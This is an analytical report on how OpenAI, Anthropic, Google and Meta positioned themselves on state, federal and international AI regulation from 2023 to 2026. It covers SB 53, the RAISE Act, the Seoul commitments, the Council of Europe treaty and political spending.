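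OpenAI could have asked for a replacement in March 2025, when the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. In the company's submission, its policy chief, Lehane (2025), instead proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government could test models, develop technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. Participating companies would get easier access to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state laws on frontier model security. The submission cited SB 1047 as an example of such state legislation, although Newsom had vetoed it almost six months earlier.

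This was a poor exchange for anyone who wanted binding rules, because a company would have escaped state laws by joining a federal scheme that imposed no duties and that it could presumably leave. OpenAI wrote in the same submission that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but it did not specify in its proposed scheme who would hold them accountable.

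In OpenAI's favour, it asked for preemption only of laws about frontier model security. This would have left in place state laws on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, which it had told Wiener states could regulate. OpenAI also had little reason to expect strict federal rules from an administration that had just revoked the existing ones. But it could have asked that preemption wait until Congress had passed a binding standard.

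In the submission, OpenAI did ask for prohibitions that would apply to others. It wanted the United States to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and to deny China access to "democratic AI systems". These requests may have had sound security reasons, but they also fit the view that companies want rules that burden their rivals.

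In 2023, Altman asked senators to license powerful models. On 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring the government to approve models before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Tech Policy Press instead reported that he applied the word to proposals that would make developers vet their own systems before release. If that is right, he was rejecting a much lighter requirement. Tech Policy Press also noted that he repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation at the hearing.

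OpenAI's requests for regulation became weaker between 2023 and 2025, even though its models became considerably more capable. This is a serious problem for the claim that its leaders simply wanted strict rules for more powerful systems. If they had, the requests should have become stronger, or at least stayed the same. The change of government explains this better than the change in technology, since Altman was now facing a Republican Senate and a president who wanted to remove barriers to AI.

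Google, like OpenAI, asked for the Action Plan to include federal preemption of state AI laws, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

### Anthropic and the ten-year moratorium

Congress soon considered a much broader form of preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget package that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The package contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium, according to press reports in June.

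Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a New York Times article on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt an instrument", because AI was advancing so fast that nobody could know what rules the country would need in ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes his main argument, that without a federal plan the moratorium would mean "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

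Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation "too blunt" but its motives "understandable". The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported his reasoning that inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and might weaken the United States in its competition with China. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reported that he wanted the White House and Congress to create a federal transparency standard requiring AI companies to disclose emerging risks.

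Anthropic and OpenAI both said they preferred federal rules. Until Congress passed any, Anthropic wanted states to remain free to act, whereas OpenAI had wanted the federal government to override the most relevant state laws, even though the federal scheme would be voluntary.

Anthropic's position hurt it politically, because the president's party had written the moratorium. But the transparency standard Amodei proposed instead would not have forbidden anything, and it would have required little change from Anthropic, which already published its safety policy. It would mostly have made competitors do the same. His article is good evidence that Anthropic accepted binding disclosure rules, but it does not show support for any prohibition.

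On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the package. In December Trump turned instead to an executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

An executive order is a weak way to override state law because, although federal law takes priority over conflicting state law under the US Constitution, the president generally cannot displace state law without authority from Congress. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The National Law Review suggested that the footnote could undermine the legal basis for the order. OpenAI's reading of the law was correct, though a company's opinion would carry little weight in court.

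### The state laws that did pass

After the veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed the final version in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
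| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Main fines | 10% of computing costs, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

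SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than to SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but they decide most of its content. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties when companies break the law. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents also matches Anthropic's earlier request. The main part of Anthropic's 2024 plan that SB 53 omits is the rule on liability after a catastrophe.

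Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before it passed. The company repeated that it preferred a federal law but said that AI development would not pause until there was one. It supported SB 53 more clearly than it had supported SB 1047, which would have required more of it.

In August 2025, OpenAI sought a way around the bill by asking Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so the request resembled the company's March submission. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the provisions that could bring the law into line with federal rules. Meta, which had sharply criticised SB 1047, called the new law a positive step.

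The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic had not endorsed that version, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the result and continued to call for a federal law.

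The technology industry lobbied for changes to the RAISE Act, but there is no good evidence that either OpenAI or Anthropic asked Hochul to remove the bill's ban on unsafe release. Their support for the signed version shows that they accepted binding rules on disclosure. In both states, however, the laws the companies supported did not include such a ban.

### Bills that limit liability

Legislators have also considered offering developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety measures. California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers, who could then have used certification as a defence in some cases. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with the support of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this form of oversight. A frontier developer's support for such a bill would have been evidence that it wanted rules that burden rivals.

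According to press coverage in April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for some disasters, including ones that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

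OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. But publishing reports would have been a small burden for the company, whereas liability for a disaster could ruin it. The bill would also have removed one of the few penalties that applied even to dangers legislators had not foreseen. OpenAI had already requested similar liability protection for voluntary participants in March 2025.

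Anthropic's opposition is consistent with its 2024 letters, in which it wanted developers to share responsibility for catastrophes, and with Amodei's later statement that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. The two companies' records on liability clearly differ.

### The federal proposals of 2026

OpenAI changed its position on federal regulation in September 2026. On 2 September, Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

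On 15 September, Lehane said the company would support the framework from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with its audits and daily fines. He said it would also support a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was developing with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. "Whatever we can get through," Lehane said, according to NDTV Profit.

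This was a real change from a "purely voluntary and optional" scheme. Political convenience also explains it less well than it explains OpenAI's position in 2025, because Trump had dismissed the existential fears about AI as "a hoax" the day before.

OpenAI's support is of limited significance for two reasons. NDTV Profit described the odds of any proposal passing that year as slim, so OpenAI could support several without much risk that one would soon bind it. Lehane was also willing to accept whatever could pass, so it is unclear which provisions OpenAI would defend if legislators began to remove them.

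The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also displace state law. Tech Times reported that it would freeze states' consumer protections for three years. By supporting the draft, OpenAI could get the preemption it had wanted since 2025, but this time in exchange for binding federal duties. That is a much better deal for the public than the earlier one, provided the federal duties survive negotiation and are stronger than the state rules they replace.

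Anthropic wrote its own draft bill that autumn. The draft's significance, like that of OpenAI's support for the House framework, depends mainly on what the company would accept in exchange for limits on state law. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium because there was no federal standard, so it could consistently support preemption under an adequate one.

The November 2026 elections made a federal law somewhat more likely. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, they gave Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which is 11 more senators and about 40 more representatives than the Democrats have. Wiblin thought an override would be hard to achieve unless legislators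 weakened the rules until they were not especially useful.

Trump's veto power makes preemption more important in any negotiation. He has tried to stop state regulation by executive order, so he might accept some federal rules if they came with limits on the states. The companies would then have to decide how weak a federal law they would accept in return.

Wiblin hopes that California will take "big steps immediately" while Congress remains stuck. A new California bill that allowed a model to be stopped would present the same choice as in 2024, but under very different conditions. OpenAI now says that such models exist and that national rules should be mandatory. If it again opposed a state law because Congress should act first, it would need to explain why California should wait for a Congress that might be unable to override a veto.

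### Political money

The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. The largest AI group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group supports a national framework for AI in place of differing state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

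Press reports and campaign filings give the following amounts for people and companies at the frontier.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | When | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | 2025 | Personal |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million | 2025 | Personal |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 | Corporate |
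| Meta | Its own political groups, including one for California | About $65 million | By February 2026 | Corporate |

Brockman's gifts do not prove what OpenAI's policy is, because the company was not among the donors that Leading the Future announced, and executives may disagree with their employers about politics. But Brockman co-founded OpenAI and signed its 2023 proposal for an international authority, and he helped fund a group that attacked the lawmaker who wrote one of the first binding laws on frontier AI. The two positions are compatible if he wanted national or international rules and objected only to state ones.

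Anthropic gave company money to Public First Action, a group on the other side of this dispute. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and it opposes preemption that would leave no adequate federal standard. The donation matches Amodei's argument against the moratorium, and it is stronger evidence of the company's position than an article because it cost more. It could also help Anthropic commercially, since the company markets itself as the careful developer.

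Meta's groups spent mainly on state elections, backing candidates friendly to the AI industry. This spending, like the company's refusal to sign the EU code, contradicts little that Meta's leaders had said.

Federal lobbying disclosures are less informative, because companies must list the issues and bills on which they lobby but not how much they spent on each or what they asked for. Meta reported spending about $26 million in 2025, but that total covers many subjects besides AI, including privacy and children's safety online. OpenAI and Anthropic, which took very different positions on state law, each reported spending about $3 million that year.

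### The record by company and bill

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Oppose | Seek amendment, then cautious support | Oppose | Oppose |
| Federal preemption without binding federal rules (2025) | Support for laws on frontier security | Oppose | Support, according to press reports | Support, according to press reports |
| SB 53 (2025) | Seek amendment | Support | No clear public position | Support once signed |
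| RAISE Act (2025) | Support once signed | Concerns about the first version; support once signed | No clear public position | No clear public position |
| Illinois SB 3444, limiting liability (2026) | Support | Oppose | No clear public position | No clear public position |
| Obernolte–Trahan framework (2026) | Support | Circulated a draft bill of its own | No clear public position | No clear public position |

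OpenAI's record changed most after mid-2026, when it moved from cooperating voluntarily with the federal government to supporting compulsory audits. Anthropic had accepted binding disclosure rules earlier, but it now also wanted the government to have the power to block a model. Hassabis called for a watchdog in July, but he was not endorsing a bill before Congress, so his call did not change Google's record on legislation.

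## What the companies accepted in international talks, and who kept the results non-binding

Only states can join a treaty, so in the talks of 2023 to 2026 governments decided whether a rule would have legal force. Companies could make promises, lobby delegations and say publicly what they wanted. We can judge the companies by how well they kept their promises and by what they asked for when governments were negotiating something stronger.

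### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park five months after OpenAI proposed its international agency. According to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted to understand AI fully before regulating it.

Twenty-eight nations, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on working towards "shared agreement and responsibility" for AI risks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to "deepen access" to their models under a plan to test them with governments before release. China did not attend the second day of the talks, which was mostly for a small group of countries "with shared values".

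The summit also led to a report on the state of AI science, overseen by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and inspired by the UN's climate panel. Days earlier, Hassabis had called for a body like that panel. Futurism's *Google AI Boss Says AI Is an Existential Threat to Humankind* reports that the day after his interview appeared, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $10 million fund for research into testing AI.

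Governments therefore adopted the mildest of the three institutions Hassabis had described, while the companies contributed access and money. Companies may have steered governments towards non-binding arrangements, but the summit's host did not want binding rules, so the result would probably have been the same without any steering. There is also no sign that the companies refused anything governments asked for.

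### The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy

In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the closest thing to a prohibition that the leading companies accepted in any of these talks. Each signatory made four promises.

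- Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them.
- Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
- "In the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

The promise not to develop or deploy went further than Anthropic's framework of June 2026, which covered only deployment. The promise also made no exception for a company whose rivals were moving ahead. But each company would set its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them, so it could easily keep the promise by choosing a threshold it never expected to reach.

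The commitments offer some protection against this. Signatories had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of situations they would consider intolerable. But according to the introduction, a company's approach to any of the eight numbered paragraphs "may evolve", as long as the company explains the change publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in the fourth paragraph, so a company could apparently drop it openly without breaking the agreement.

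The largest gap was that companies could choose their own risk thresholds, and governments undertook to fill it. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it they agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes. But the statement governments issued at the next summit, in Paris, contained no shared thresholds.

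### How far the signatories kept the Seoul promise

The signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not kept all their promises.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, had published a framework for severe risks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices.

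In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| What the signatories promised | What the assessors found |
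|---|---|
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Twelve of twenty had done so by December 2025 |
| Define intolerable risk | All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept |
| Set out what they will do if a model crosses a threshold | Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause |
| Not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own |
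| Explain changes publicly | Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification |
| Assign responsibility for keeping the commitments | Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors |

Overall scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and they compared a young industry with ones that have managed danger for decades, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise. But a company with the median score could have tripled it, to 54%, by adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion, so the immaturity of the science only partly explains the low scores.

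The weaker pause pledges are more serious, because they concern the only promise at Seoul that could have stopped a model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could affect its assessments, but its finding about the pledges does not depend much on judgement, at least for Anthropic, whose old and new policies are both public.

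Unlike the Seoul promise, Anthropic's 2026 policy makes an exception if competitors move ahead with weak safeguards. Anthropic explained this change publicly, so it probably did not technically break the commitments, but this also means the commitments could not bind a company to their most important clause.

Stelling and colleagues report that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which also loosens the promise and could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose each company refuses to release a model that adds more than one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already available. The first company releases a model that adds 0.9 points. Once its rivals catch up, that risk becomes part of the baseline, and a company releases a model that adds another 0.9. After five rounds, the total has risen by 4.5 points, although no company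 has crossed its threshold.

The promised transparency also seems to have achieved little among the companies themselves. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, that it increasingly made major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Its main American rivals had all signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks.

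In some places, rules followed the Seoul commitments. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. This is roughly the order OpenAI proposed in 2023, with voluntary steps before national rules.

The EU code contains a version of the Seoul promise. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they still set the criteria themselves. SB 53 contains no such promise. It lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vague.

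### The treaty that could have covered companies

In 2022 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began negotiating what became the first binding international treaty on AI, which also covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators disagreed most sharply over whether its obligations should apply to private companies.

By June 2023 the United States was leading a push to leave companies out of an international AI treaty, according to *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, published that month by the news site Euractiv. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that in January 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies. They wanted it to cover a country's companies only if that country opted in. The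 European Commission opposed this because it would weaken human rights protection in the private sector, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*.

Under the compromise, each state must deal with the risks that companies create, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to those companies or take other measures. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* described this as letting states "pick and choose". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called it "a significant loophole".

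The United States, the UK and Israel signed the treaty when it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A state must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

The treaty doesn't forbid any use of AI either. Each party must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it can decide for itself. Campaign groups such as Access Now had asked for explicit prohibitions.

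The governments had their own reasons for wanting a soft treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, reports that American officials did not want to get ahead of Congress, which was still debating its approach, and that the Biden administration could act only within existing law. The officials therefore favoured general principles and a treaty limited to governments' own use of AI. Many EU states cared more about attracting signatories than about strict wording, partly because the AI Act would apply to them whatever the treaty required.

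The evidence of business influence is thinner. More than 200 participants answered a 2021 consultation on what kind of agreement to negotiate, and a binding one had broad support. A minority, particularly from business and technical communities, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation, and some respondents argued that self-regulation could replace binding measures. Hoxtell does not attribute these views to any particular frontier developer. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, guessed that corporate lobbying was "very likely" one reason politicians' bold promises to rein in Big Tech disappeared during negotiations.

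OpenAI did not mention this treaty when it proposed its international authority in May 2023. The omission fits the company's narrow focus on superintelligence, since the treaty concerned matters such as discrimination and privacy. But if OpenAI wanted governments to get used to binding international rules on AI, it could have supported the one treaty they were already negotiating.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

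At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement calling for closer coordination on AI governance, according to Hindustan Times' *Global cooperation on AI necessary but 'difficult' in today's geopolitical context*. The United States and the UK refused to sign it, although it was non-binding. US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry.

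Other governments were also losing interest in the risks. A contributor to Lawfare noted that the summit focused heavily on economic opportunities. Later that year, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not mention dangers such as AI-powered biological threats.

Two company leaders wanted more than the governments were offering. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, and Hassabis said that June that any meaningful rules would need international cooperation, which looked "quite difficult" in the political climate. He asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" but did not propose a particular agreement. Such remarks commit a company to very little, so they are only weak evidence that it would accept a binding rule.

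The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended with a non-binding declaration that both the United States and China endorsed. Frontier companies made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These were much weaker than the Seoul commitments because no company promised to hold back any model. Altman again said the world might need something like the IAEA for AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

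The UN process has not produced binding rules either. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose obligations. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Secretary-General Guterres called for a global governance system at the first Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July.

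### Who signed the calls for red lines and a ban

While governments were moving away from limits, two public appeals asked for prohibitions. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed one of them, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit, with strong enforcement. The signatories included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

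They signed as individuals, and their employers did not endorse the call. This suggests that some senior staff were more willing than their companies to support prohibitions in principle. Governments had not agreed on any such red lines by early December 2026.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not sign.

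Their refusal was consistent with the arguments of OpenAI's leaders in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 that stopping was neither practical nor desirable. OpenAI later said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control, which is close to the statement's aim, but the statement would have taken the decision away from the developers.

### The appeals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, was more cautious than either of these appeals. It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development but not to impose a limit. Its signatories were also individuals, though Amodei's name came closer to a company endorsement than most. He later used the letter's title for his own plan.

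The plan's third and last step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express reported that he suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. An agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement could follow. He considered a full global pause unlikely because governments would struggle to verify compliance.

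A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be a real prohibition that AI companies would have to enforce in their models. Anthropic would have to change little, since it already has protections against such misuse. But a company willing to accept this ban by treaty has gone further than any company did at Bletchley.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. The United States and China can each veto any binding measure in the Council. That month, the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI, and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents. The agreement does not restrict anyone's AI development, though the talks may eventually lead to limits.

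On 30 November, Britain made the clearest offer of a new international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails.

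- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute saw no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wanted an agreement by the November 2027 G20 summit, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

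None of the four guardrails limits capability or bans any kind of model, and Burnham has not said whether the compact would be binding. A rule that humans must always keep control could become a ban if governments forbade systems that people cannot control, or it could remain a general aim that every developer already claims to share.

Hassabis endorsed the call the same day and said he looked forward to helping governments "get this balance right", according to VandeHei and Allen. Both he and Amodei had spoken to Burnham two days earlier. That week, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said "there is no path forward without regulation".

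Hassabis risked little by supporting a compact that nobody had written. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. His response to those standards will be more informative, especially his response to any that would let outsiders stop a Google model.

### Whether companies or governments kept the agreements soft

The case against the companies rests mainly on a pattern in which their leaders offered access to models, a scientific panel and thresholds the companies would set themselves, and governments largely accepted these instead of binding rules. Governments also depended on the companies for expertise and the models they wanted to test, which gave the companies influence even when they asked for nothing.

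But a host that did not want binding rules would have welcomed the same offers. Sunak did not want to regulate yet, and the Biden administration had legal and political reasons to keep companies out of the Council of Europe treaty. Without records of what companies told these governments in private, the pattern does not show whether companies steered officials or gave them what they already wanted.

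The American record since 2025 is stronger evidence of governments' role. In September 2026, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Alberto recounts that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump's position goes against both public opinion and the companies' appeals. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

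His administration has also resisted steps that would have placed almost no burden on the companies. Hassabis, Suleyman and Schmidt had all called in 2023 for an international scientific panel, yet the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's version. That vote is easier to explain as opposition to international oversight in general than as loyalty to the companies' wishes.

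China objected specifically to Amodei's proposal. According to Alberto's second-hand account, Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

The complaint has some basis. Amodei wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and argued that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both sides would have more room to negotiate. He was in effect asking China to accept limits after falling further behind. China signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations, which imposed no obligations, so its record does not show whether it would accept binding rules that treated both countries equally.

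In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", as VandeHei and Allen put it. Support from the leading companies was not enough to produce binding rules in that time, which makes it hard to blame the companies alone for the lack of them in late 2026.

But it cannot show what caused the earlier outcomes. Suppose a binding rule fails whenever either the companies or the US government opposes it. If both oppose it in one year and only the government does in another, it fails both times. The second failure shows that the government's opposition is enough to block the rule, but not whether the companies' opposition alone would have been enough in the first year.

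The governments were also different. Biden had been willing to require developers to report their safety tests, and might have accepted more in an international agreement if the companies had pressed him. Eleven weeks is also very little time to negotiate a treaty or pass a law. Most of the companies' 2026 proposals concerned American legislation, so they did not fully test what governments would accept internationally.

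Past lobbying may also have influenced the government's present position. In its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI presented China as a rival that America had to beat. Trump now uses a similar argument against slowing down. He probably would have held that view anyway, but if the companies' earlier arguments strengthened it, their later appeals were partly an attempt to reverse the effects of their own lobbying.

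Better evidence would have to come from inside the talks. Documents that TIME obtained in 2023 showed which clauses of the AI Act OpenAI wanted to change. Similar records from the Seoul summit or the Council of Europe negotiations could show whether any company asked a government to weaken a text, and whether the government had already decided to do so.
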